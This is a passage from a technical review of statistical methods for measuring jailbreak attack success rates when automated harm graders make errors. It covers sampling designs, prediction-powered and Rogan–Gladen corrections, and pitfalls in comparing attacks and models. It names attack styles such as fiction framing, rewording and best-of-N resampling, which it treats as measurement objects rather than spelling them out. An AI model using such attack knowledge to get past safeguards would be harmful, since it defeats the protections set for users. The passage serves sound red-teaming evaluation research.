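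Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the benefits of strata, unequal allocation and statistical correction separately. They used three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems from AttributedQA, with 1,000 answers per system. They hid the human labels, revealed a quarter of them according to each sampling rule, and compared the resulting estimates with the full human results.

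The simplest design was hard to improve on. It divides the responses into ten groups by grader score, has humans label the same share of each group, and averages the labels, weighting each group by its size. On the preference datasets, not grouping by score raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. When the researchers shuffled the scores, grouping by score no longer helped, so the gain came from the information in the scores.

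Adding a PPI-style correction to the grouped estimate had little effect, because the groups already captured most of the useful information in the grader's scores. Even the best possible linear correction within each group, chosen with knowledge of every human label, would have reduced the error by only 1.0% to 5.3%. Correction had more room to reduce the error when there were fewer groups. A tester who uses many groups can therefore report a weighted count of the human labels without fitting any model.

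### Choosing individual responses

Active inference extends this idea to individual responses. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each response its own chance π of receiving a human label, which is higher where the predictive model is less certain. They then correct for this unequal sampling. If f is the model's prediction and y is the human label (1 for harmful and 0 for harmless), a labelled response contributes

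f + (y − f)/π

and an unlabelled one contributes f. The estimate is the average over all responses. A response with a 2% chance of being labelled stands for 50 like it, so the tester multiplies the error found on it by 50. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of probabilities, provided that every response has some chance of being labelled. When the probabilities are all equal, it is plain PPI.

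The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, √(average of (y − f)²). In the invented test, half of the flags and 1.2% of the unflagged verdicts are wrong, so the best probabilities are 13.0% for flagged responses and 2.0% for unflagged ones, or about 234 and 166 labels. The interval narrows from ±3.1 points with plain PPI to ±2.1. It is still wider than the ±1.8 from stratified sampling because the formula counts every flagged response as harmful and every unflagged one as harmless. If the tester replaces the verdicts with the harmful share in each group, 50% and 1.2%, both the probabilities and the interval match those from Neyman allocation.

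Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on a political survey, census data and protein measurements. They compared the number of labels it needed with the number needed when using only human labels (or measurements) and when using PPI with uniform sampling.

| Quantity estimated | Saving over labels alone | Saving over uniform PPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of Joe Biden's post-election messaging | Over 85% | About 25% |
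| Approval of Donald Trump's post-election messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Association between two protein properties | Over 75% | 20–25% |

The last column shows the saving from choosing which labels to collect. It is about a quarter in most rows, because much of the larger saving comes from the predictions themselves. The models were trained on related data or, in the protein study, were highly specialised, so a general-purpose safety grader may not do as well.

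*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) applies similar rules to any pairing of a cheap rater and an expensive one, including a small and a large language model. In its experiments, whether active labelling beat ordinary estimation depended on the cheap rater's overall error, the variance of the expensive rater's labels, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors were spread. The invented grader makes 90% of its errors on the 18% of responses that it flagged, and this unevenness favours active labelling.

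### When the grader is confidently wrong

Active inference is unreliable when the grader assigns high confidence to a wrong verdict. Humans are unlikely to label that response, and if they do, the error gets a large weight in the estimate.

Suppose the invented grader gives every flagged response a 50% chance of harm, which is right, and every unflagged one a 0.1% chance, when the true figure is 1.2%. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the probability of the less likely label. Under that rule, about 396 of the 400 labels go to flagged responses and only about 4 to unflagged ones, so each label on an unflagged response represents about 2,270 responses.

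In about 96% of studies, people would label none of the 100 misses. The estimate would then be close to 9%, with an interval of about ±1 point that often excludes the true 10%. In the other 4%, a single labeled miss would raise the estimate by about 23 points. The estimate would be correct on average over many studies, but almost no individual study would come close to that average by accurately measuring how many misses there were.

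To remedy this, Zrnic and Candès suggest mixing the chosen probabilities with uniform ones. If the tester weights the two equally, every response has at least a 2% chance of being labelled. About 166 labels then go to unflagged responses, and the interval is ±1.8 points despite the bad confidence scores.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show the same failure on real survey data. They used a model to choose whom to survey about a presidential candidate, but its uncertainty estimates were poor because they had trained it on a small dataset. Active sampling gave less precise results than uniform sampling. Their method mixes the two in a proportion based on an estimate of how large the model's errors are, and allows for mistakes in that estimate. It did better than either alone. The guarantee that it will do no worse than uniform sampling requires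 large samples and good estimates of the errors. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning a labelling rule that varies smoothly with the uncertainty scores.

Some of the responses that humans label may have to be chosen at random. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, study rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next. They prove that with an imperfect grader, valid inference requires continued random sampling, but a better grader reduces the amount needed.

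#### Confidence scores on 19 systems

Liu and colleagues' results on AttributedQA show how often overconfidence matters in practice. They divided 250 labels per system among the score groups according to the grader's confidence. Compared with labelling the same share of every group, this reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

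In the system with the largest increase, the grader gave the answers in its top-scoring group almost 100% confidence of being supported, but people agreed with the grader on only 77% of them. These confidence scores made it seem that more labels would reveal little about the group, so its allocation fell from 25 labels to 5. A safety grader could cause the same mistake if it gives a response a high confidence of being harmless because the response opens with a refusal.

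Making the grader's confidence scores less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations across all the datasets, while making them more extreme increased it in 26. A tester with no evidence that the scores are accurate can get a similar effect by setting a minimum number of labels for each group.

Active methods also looked weaker against a better baseline, a simple design with ten score groups. The robust method of Li and colleagues beat uniform sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the ten-group design for only 4. A standard active method beat that design for 7. The robust method also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the budget in about 48% of runs.

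#### Using a pilot to set the split

A tester could instead label a small pilot sample to find out where the grader makes mistakes, then use the results to allocate the remaining labels. Liu and colleagues tried this, using a fifth of the labels for the pilot. Pooling the pilot labels with the later ones can bias the estimate. If a group's pilot labels happen to show few errors, that group receives few further labels, so the pilot labels keep much of their weight in its estimated error rate.

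In experiments on AttributedQA, this bias reached 1.8 points, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 75% to 91% of the time. Averaging the pilot-based split with one based on the grader's scores gave lower error than the score-based split alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but the intervals still contained the true rate 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference datasets, the averaged split improved on the score-based split in only one of eight configurations.

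Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that testers without relevant past labels fix the groups and the number of labels in each before labelling starts, and label the same share of every group. In a safety test, there is a stronger case for labelling a larger share of flagged responses than unflagged ones, because the flagged responses are usually a much more even mix of harmful and harmless. The tester can base the split of labels between the two groups on an earlier validation of the same grader, since an inaccurate guess affects only the precision of the estimate as long as the weights are correct.

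## Whether error rates hold across attacks, models and harms

Using an old validation to correct a new attack success rate (ASR) is riskier than using it to decide how to split new labels, because the correction will be wrong if the grader's error rates have changed. These rates can change a great deal. For example, the MLCommons ensemble flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses in its labelled sample, but only 1.56% of all responses to plain requests about violent crime.

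### What each correction assumes

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in the labelled sample and the graded set, though the share of harmful responses can differ. Plain PPI assumes that the grader's average error (false alarms minus misses, as a share of all responses) is the same in both. PPI++ in effect treats flagged and unflagged responses separately, and assumes that the harmful share of each group is the same in the labelled sample as in the graded set.

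A random sample of the graded set satisfies all of these assumptions, so the differences between them matter only when the labels come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues argue that the labels often do. Human labels are expensive, so testers collect them once and reuse them for new batches of responses, which have different true ASRs. If the grader and its prompt stay the same, its sensitivity and specificity may too, even though its precision changes with the ASR.

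Lee and colleagues simulated this with a grader that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The grader scored 1,000 responses, of which 50% were truly positive. The labelled sample had 200 responses, and its positive rate varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased across that range. The formulas give the following biases, in percentage points, when the sample's positive rate is 25% and 75%.

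| Method | Labelled sample 25% positive | Labelled sample 75% positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | −25 | +25 |
| Flagged and unflagged counted separately | −18 | +16 |
| Plain PPI | −10 | +10 |
| Uncorrected flagged rate | +10 | +10 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0 | 0 |

With labels this unrepresentative, plain PPI is as far off as no correction at all, and counting the two groups separately is worse.

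*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the same prediction, although it proposes a rival to Rogan–Gladen that converts a grader's score into an expected human label. When the positive share of the labelled data varied from 30% to 70%, Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the rival method was off by 14 points in either direction at 30% and 70%. When the shares matched, the rival method needed far fewer labels for the same precision.

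PPI is intended to be used with a fresh random sample of labels from every graded set. The sample then matches the set on average in both its harmful share and the grader's error rates, whatever they are. Lee and colleagues' result therefore applies to reusing labels, and it doesn't show that PPI is biased when used as intended. A tester who can't collect new labels needs to know whether the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed from one set to another.

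### When the error rates themselves change

Suppose a tester reuses old labels, and both the ASR and the grader's error rates have changed. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then off by

[(1 − ASR) × change in false alarm rate + ASR × change in sensitivity] / J

where ASR is the new true rate and J comes from the old labels. Plain PPI is off by the part in square brackets, without the division by J, plus

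(1 − J) × (harmful share of the old labels − ASR)

A change in the harmful share doesn't bias Rogan–Gladen, but the method magnifies any change in the error rates. In the invented test, if the ASR stays at 10% and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 14%, Rogan–Gladen overstates the ASR by 4.5 points, while plain PPI overstates it by 3.6 points.

Sensitivity again matters much less at this ASR, because it would have to drop from 90% to 54% to move the Rogan–Gladen estimate as far in the other direction.

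*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) shows how much can depend on a small false alarm rate. Between its two phases of testing, the log-odds of a successful attack rose by an average of 2.33 for six small models and 2.00 for six large ones. The grader's error rates on these responses were unknown, so the paper applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and false alarm rate of 1%. This reduced the gap between small and large models from 0.33 to 0.03. A false alarm rate above about 1.8% would have accounted for the lowest first-phase success rates entirely.

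#### Why a false alarm rate is not a fixed property

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the Rogan–Gladen correction requires the grader's verdict to depend only on whether the response is truly positive. Harm graders are unlikely to meet this condition, because some harmless responses are much easier to recognise than others. For example, a one-line refusal is easier to recognise as harmless than a long answer that discusses the topic without giving usable help.

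Suppose the invented grader flags 2% of plain refusals and 34% of other harmless responses. If three-quarters of the harmless responses are refusals, the overall false alarm rate is 10%, as before. A new attack then makes the model refuse less often, so that only half of the harmless responses are refusals, but the true ASR stays at 10%. The grader still flags each kind of response at the same rate, but its overall false alarm rate rises to 18%. It now flags 25.2% of all responses, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates estimates the ASR at 19%.

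Jailbreaks are designed to produce this kind of change, so testers should expect false alarm rates to differ between plain requests and attacks, and from one attack to another.

### Error rates that cannot apply: MLCommons

If a grader does better than chance, its flagged rate must lie between its false alarm rate and its sensitivity, apart from sampling error. A tester can therefore check borrowed error rates without new labels by looking for groups of responses whose flagged rates fall outside that range.

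The MLCommons ensemble's measured false alarm rate of 37.9% fails this check, because it is higher than every pooled rate that Maple and colleagues report for the benchmark. For each group in the following table, the ensemble's average false alarm rate could not have been higher than the rate shown.

| Group of responses | Flagged rate |
| --- | --- |
| Plain requests, violent crimes (lowest hazard) | 1.56% |
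| Plain requests, all hazards | 11.08% |
| Plain requests, sexual content (highest hazard) | 20.31% |
| Attacks, child sexual exploitation (lowest hazard) | 14.78% |
| Attacks, all hazards | 18.65% |
| Attacks, intellectual property (highest hazard) | 22.66% |
| Attacks, role-play and templates (highest attack category) | 35.7% |

The violent-crime figure is based on 3 flags in 192 responses, from 24 requests sent to each of eight models. At a false alarm rate of 37.9%, the ensemble would have flagged about 73 of those responses even if none were harmful.

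The averages also rule out the measured false alarm rate for at least five of the eight models under attack and at least six on plain requests. If four models had flagged rates of at least 37.9% under attack, the average would be at least 18.95%, which is more than the reported 18.65%. The same reasoning applies to plain requests.

Differences between the labelled sample and the benchmark could explain this. The labelled sample covered only 15 seed prompts and a partly different group of models, and it lacked two attacks that were added to the benchmark later. Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. The ensemble also checks for refusals first and marks clear ones as safe, so it should raise few false alarms on a model that mostly refuses.

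They also used the labelled sample to choose the ensemble, which normally makes the measured error rates too low. But the false alarm rate on the benchmark is lower than the measured one, so the difference between the two sets of responses must outweigh any bias from that choice.

Error rates measured for one version of a benchmark are also weak evidence of the error rates for the next. MLCommons reports a miss rate of 17.1% and a false alarm rate of 29.7% for the grader in version 0.5.

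#### Does a reference system absorb the error?

Maple and colleagues divide each model's flagged rate by that of a fixed reference model and grade the ratio, without correcting the rates themselves. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". They expect dividing by the reference rate to offset part of the error that the models have in common.

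Dividing one model's flagged rate by another's can correct for a shared miss rate but not a shared false alarm rate. If a grader made no false alarms and had the same sensitivity on every model, each flagged rate would be the ASR times that sensitivity, and the sensitivity would cancel in the ratio. False alarms add a similar amount to every rate, which pulls the ratios towards 1. The invented grader has identical error rates on all three models below, but it would give two of them the wrong grade.

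| Model | True ASR | Flagged rate | True ratio and grade | Reported ratio and grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer model | 1% | 10.8% | 0.1, Very Good | 0.6, Good |
| Reference | 10% | 18.0% | 1.0, Good | 1.0, Good |
| Weaker model | 40% | 42.0% | 4.0, Poor | 2.3, Fair |

The top grade, "Excellent", uses an absolute limit instead of a ratio. A model earns it if the ensemble flags no more than 0.1% of its responses, which requires a false alarm rate of about 0.1% or less on that model.

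### Are graders no better than a coin toss?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that graders' error rates vary so much with the attack, model and topic that their verdicts on attacked models are barely better than chance. The study sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both without an attack and with four different attacks. People rated the responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

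On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each model and attack pair, the graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy on balanced data is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so J is twice the accuracy minus one, or between 0.06 and 0.14. Changing the grader's cut-off would not have helped much. For JailJudge on one model, the chance that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

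The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when the counts imply 22% and 78%. The percentages are wrong, because the paper also says that the number of responses falls with each rating from 1 to 5. The two harmless ratings, 1 and 2, must therefore account for at least 40% of responses, which rules out 22%.

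#### Only the hard cases

The result applies more narrowly than the title suggests, because people labelled only responses that another grader, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had flagged. The paper's reason is that most attacks fail, so labelling obvious refusals would use up the budget. But the four graders would have been right most often on those refusals.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a second grader scores the same 10,000 responses as the grader in the invented test. It also has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the two graders tend to make the same mistakes.

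| Response | Total | Flagged by second grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, flagged by first grader | 900 | 850 |
| Harmful, missed by first grader | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless, flagged by first grader | 900 | 600 |
| Harmless, passed by first grader | 8,100 | 300 |

On the 1,800 responses that the first grader flagged, the second has a sensitivity of 94% but a specificity of 33%. Its accuracy on balanced data is 64%, although it grades 90% of all responses correctly. Using that sensitivity and specificity in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the whole test would give an ASR far below zero.

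The four real graders appear to share mistakes. When the researchers tested each grader on responses that all the others had misjudged, accuracy fell as low as 17%. This supports the paper's conclusion that combining graders won't fix their errors, and it means agreement between graders can't replace human labels. The shared mistakes also make it more likely that selecting responses by StrongREJECT's verdict lowered the accuracy of all four.

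The study is more informative about StrongREJECT's own precision, which was about 22% in this sample. If an attack generates many responses and keeps any that a grader flags, most of its "successes" could therefore be false alarms.

Evidence that accuracy varies between models and attacks is less clear. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model. But the balanced subset has 2,746 responses across 20 pairings of model and attack, or about 137 per pairing. Each accuracy therefore has a margin of error of about ±8 points, and some differences between pairings are probably due to chance.

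#### Correcting by precision alone

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N sampling appeared to be the strongest attack before this correction and was the weakest after it. Any estimate based only on flagged responses leaves out the successful attacks the grader missed, so the corrected rate equals the true ASR times the grader's sensitivity (9% instead of 10% in the invented test).

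This correction can make the estimate less accurate if the grader tends to miss successful attacks. With the *AI Security Leaderboard* grader's measured error rates and a true ASR of 10%, the flagged rate would be 9.7%. Multiplying by the precision of 79% lowers it to 7.6%, which is further from the true rate. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the study can't show how many misses the correction leaves out, or whether they are more common for some attacks than for others.

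*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same correction with better justification, because two audits had found that its grader produced many false positives but few false negatives. Across 150 models, the correction lowered the average attack success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

### Different miss rates for different harms

The *AI Security Leaderboard* validation found that its grader missed 33.3% of harmful biology responses but only 11.4% of harmful cyber responses. If these rates are right, correcting both domains with the overall miss rate of 23.6% would create a false difference between them. For example, if both had a true ASR of 50% and the overall false alarm rate of 2.3%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate an ASR of about 43% for biology and 58% for cyber.

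However, the labels don't firmly establish that the miss rates differ. Biology and cyber are the extremes of five domains, and choosing them after seeing the results exaggerates the difference. A chi-squared test on all five miss rates gives a p-value of about 0.11, so variation at least this large would arise about one time in nine if the true rates were equal.

Even so, the possibility matters because the leaderboard calls a jailbreak universal in a domain if the grader flags responses to at least 54 of 72 prompts (75%). Suppose a jailbreak worked on every biology prompt and the grader missed a third of the responses at random. The grader would flag 48 on average, and the jailbreak would count as universal only about 8% of the time. If the jailbreak also worked on every cyber prompt, the grader would flag about 64 of those responses, and the jailbreak would almost always count as universal.

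Random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it found some for both models in every other domain. Better biology safeguards may be the reason, but a grader that misses more jailbreaks in biology would produce the same pattern. Biology attacks could at least reach the threshold for a universal jailbreak, since expert-designed attacks produced ten for the older Grok 4.3. The grader may mostly miss weaker jailbreaks, which would affect this count less.

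The balanced samples for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can also make the measured miss rates too low. In those samples, 58 of the 206 unflagged responses (28%) were harmful, as were 188 of the 194 flagged ones (97%). If those shares held in a set where the grader flagged 25% of responses, it would miss 47% of the harmful ones. If it flagged 10%, it would miss 72%.

Finally, most of the labelled responses come from models that the headline results don't cover. Those results compare Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the labelled sample. Applying the error rates to the other three assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on their responses as on those of their predecessors.

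### Separate labels, response features and fresh samples

#### Labelling each attack or model separately

A random sample drawn across a whole test gives an unbiased overall ASR even if the grader's errors differ between attacks, but not the right ASR for each attack. Suppose a test has two attacks of equal size, both with a true ASR of 10%. The grader catches 90% of real successes in both, but its false alarm rate is 5% on one and 15% on the other. The flagged rates are then 13.5% and 22.5%. Subtracting the overall error of 8 points gives 5.5% and 14.5%, which average to the correct 10% but are each off by 4.5 points.

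Correcting each attack with its own random labels solves this problem but requires many more labels. In the invented test, PPI++ needed 545 labels for an interval of ±2 points. A study of 20 attack-model pairs, each like the invented test, would need about 10,900 labels to reach the same precision for every pair.

A tester could try to avoid this problem by first checking whether the error rates differ. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* estimated the grader's precision separately for each source of prompts. Under a rule set in advance, it would also have done so for each group of training data if a permutation test gave a p-value below 0.01. The test detected no difference between the 25 training recipes. The paper warns that this is not evidence that the grader errs alike on all of them, because the precision estimates for single recipes ranged from 1% to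 89%, each based on few flagged responses.

In the invented test, a change in the false alarm rate from 10% to 14% puts the Rogan–Gladen estimate off by 4.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1,030 responses labeled harmless from each group, which is more labels than it takes to estimate each group's ASR directly.

#### Using features of the responses

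Lee and colleagues suggest letting the error rates vary with an observable feature, such as response length. The tester groups the responses by that feature, estimates sensitivity and specificity within each group, corrects each group's attack success rate, and averages the corrected rates, weighted by group size.

This would fix the earlier example in which an attack made the model refuse less often. Assume that a simple rule can identify plain refusals and that none of them is harmful. The new attack produces 4,500 refusals and 5,500 other responses, of which the grader flags 2,430, or 44.2%. On responses that aren't refusals, its sensitivity is 90% and its false alarm rate 34%, so

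harmful share = (0.442 − 0.34) / (0.90 − 0.34) = 18.2%

That is 1,000 of the 5,500, which gives the correct ASR of 10% for the whole test.

The correction is less precise than before, because J is only 0.56 among non-refusals and fewer labels are available to estimate it. It also works only if the chosen feature captures what changed. If the new attack also produced answers in code or in another language, the false alarm rate among non-refusals could change.

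#### Checking old labels with a few new ones

*Causal Judge Evaluation* reuses an old calibration only if it passes a test of whether it still holds on the new data. A simple version for safety tests is to have people label a small random sample of the new responses and check whether the number of successful attacks they find is compatible with the corrected rate.

This check catches large failures more reliably than small ones. In the example above, the old error rates give a corrected ASR of 19% when the true ASR is 10%. With 100 fresh labels, the Clopper–Pearson interval would exclude 19% about 70% of the time. If the false alarm rate had risen only to 14%, the corrected ASR would be 14.5%, and 100 labels would expose the error only about 20% of the time. With 400 labels, that would rise to about 75%. But with 400 fresh labels, PPI++ can estimate the ASR to within 2.3 points without using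 the old labels.

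## Comparing attacks, and counting repeated attempts

Unequal grader errors can create false differences between attacks, just as they can between models, and a correction doesn't always remove them. Suppose attacks A and B both truly succeed 10% of the time. The grader's sensitivity is 90% on both, but its specificity is 90% on A and 80% on B. A tester with human labels only for A might use A's error rates to correct both attacks' measured success rates.

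| | Attack A | Attack B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True ASR | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Flagged rate | 18% | 27% | 9 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 10% | 21% | 11 points |
| Corrected with each attack's own error rates | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The shared correction makes the false difference larger. When the tester subtracts one Rogan–Gladen estimate from the other, the false alarm rate cancels, which leaves

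difference in corrected ASRs = (flagged rate on B − flagged rate on A) / J

If the grader's error rates are the same on both attacks, grader error multiplies the true difference in success rates by J, so dividing the measured difference by J is the right correction. But for any grader better than chance, dividing by J can't change which attack comes out ahead, so it can't fix a wrong ranking. The result also looks precise, because with 400 labels for A and 10,000 graded responses per attack, the interval on the 11-point difference is only ±2.0 points.

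### A confident answer with the wrong sign

James Fiedler studied this failure in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, in simulations and on a real benchmark. The simulated models differed in accuracy by 5 points. When J was 0.05 higher on one model, the shared correction's intervals contained the true difference too rarely, even at moderate values of J. In a second set of simulations, J was 0.3 on the first model and up to 0.6 on the second. At the largest gap, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals were less reliable. A J of 0.3 is low for a safety grader (the *AI Security Leaderboard* grader's was 0.74), so shared corrections will usually magnify errors less than in that second set.

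The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The task is grading answers rather than harm, but the answer key shows whether each response is correct. Two language models graded the responses. Each read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the labelled sample and the rest as the graded set. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the estimated differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

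| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

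The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model, because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38, the grader's J on Qwen's answers, which gave about −33 and made the error larger. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

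PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the difference. With twice as many labels, it estimated a difference of +14.2 points for Mistral Large, about 3.5 standard errors from the truth. Fiedler links such misses to the graders' poor quality, but a poor grader doesn't bias PPI++ when the labels are chosen at random. A random split would rarely produce an error this large, so the labelled and graded questions may have differed for some reason other than chance.

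### What J can't diagnose

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction, and reporting the difference in J with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing the correction, but an interval that includes zero is only weak reassurance. On the mathematics questions in the same study, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both graders. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

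Comparing J also misses differences in sensitivity and false alarm rate that cancel out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems with a true ASR of 50% and a grader that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected flagged rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false alarm rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. J is 0.60 on both, so the proposed diagnostic would not detect the problem.

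When harmful responses are rare, the difference in J is also hard to estimate. In the opening example, J is 0.80 on attack A and 0.70 on attack B. With 400 random labels for each attack, a test at the 5% level would detect that difference only about 28% of the time, because each estimate of J depends on a sensitivity estimated from about 40 harmful responses. Comparing the two specificities would detect their difference about 97% of the time. A tester should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for each target system and attack method.

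The MLCommons benchmark's main result is a difference of this kind. Maple and colleagues define a "Resilience Gap" as the flagged rate under attack minus the flagged rate on plain requests. The gap averaged 7.57 points. If the grader's false alarm rate were about 8 points higher on attacked responses, that would produce the whole gap even if the attacks obtained no extra harmful help. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps. These models may have recognised and refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, but the paper also lists grader behaviour among the possible causes.

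### Intervals for a difference

The MLCommons design makes differences easier to estimate because it uses the same prompts with and without an attack. Some prompts are easier to attack successfully than others, whichever attack a tester uses. Comparing two attacks on the same prompts removes much of that variation.

Suppose people label one response per attack for each of 400 prompts. Both attacks succeed on 22 prompts, only A succeeds on another 18, and only B on a different 18. Each attack has an ASR of 10%. The variance of the difference is

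[share of prompts where the outcomes differ − (difference in ASR)²] / number of prompts

which is 0.09/400, so the interval is ±2.9 points. If the two attacks had used different prompts, the interval would be ±4.2 points from the same 800 labels. Using PPI++ with 10,000 graded responses per attack narrows these to about ±2.7 and ±3.5, assuming that the grader's errors on the two responses to a prompt are unrelated.

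A tester can get an interval for almost any corrected difference by resampling, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Keep every response, verdict and human label that belongs to each one.
2. Recalculate the corrected rate for each attack and subtract.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

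Drawing individual responses instead would break the pairs and treat related responses as independent. For example, the MLCommons benchmark has 192 plain-request responses per hazard, from 24 prompts. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.2, those 192 responses would give about as much precision as 80 independent ones. This correlation widens the interval for a single rate but narrows the interval for a difference between attacks.

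If the labels come from a separate sample, the tester should redraw that sample once in each repetition and use the resulting error rates for both attacks, because any mistake in those rates affects both estimates together. In the opening example, treating the two corrected rates as independent would give an interval of ±5.6 points for their difference instead of ±2.0. Neither interval accounts for possible differences in the error rates between the attacks.

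### Do the two rates measure the same thing?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities being estimated must be comparable, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. Better grading helps only with the second condition.

Their main example is a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and an established rival scored 31%. For each prompt, the first attack sampled 392 responses under various settings and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. The rival sampled only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful response, so the two scores are weak evidence of which attack is better.

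Repeating a plain prompt many times can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B fifty times, at a setting that makes its text very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, using a different grader, had reported success rates of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model and 31% for a single response to the plain prompts. Some of the 83% may be grader error, since very random text is often nonsense. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found that a later Llama model quickly became incoherent at such settings.

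Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number of attempts. On the Vicuna model, an attack that wraps requests in fiction scored 32% with one response per prompt, while an attack that rewords them scored 64% with up to 25. When each had at most five responses, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewording attack scored 16%. The rewording attack also went from five independent searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

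Both papers recommend comparing an attack with the unmodified prompt, sent the same number of times. The comparison shows how much the attack adds beyond the effect of extra attempts. It also reveals some grader error, because the grader raises false alarms on repeats of the unmodified prompt too.

### False successes over repeated attempts

Counting prompts instead of responses gives a prompt-level ASR, the share of prompts with at least one flag in K attempts. Suppose that none of the responses to a prompt is harmful, and that the grader flags each one with probability f. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − f)^K. The chance of a false success is therefore

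1 − (1 − f)^K

If a grader has a false alarm rate of 1% and its errors are independent, a prompt that never yields harmful help has a 10% chance of being flagged at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If 10% of prompts truly yielded harmful help within 100 attempts, the reported prompt-level attack success rate would be about 67%.

The chance of a false success over 100 attempts stays below 5% only if f is below about 0.05%. To show that, a tester would need about 5,840 human-labelled harmless responses with no false alarms among them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per prompt, and the same guarantee would then require about 584,000 labels.

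#### When false alarms cluster

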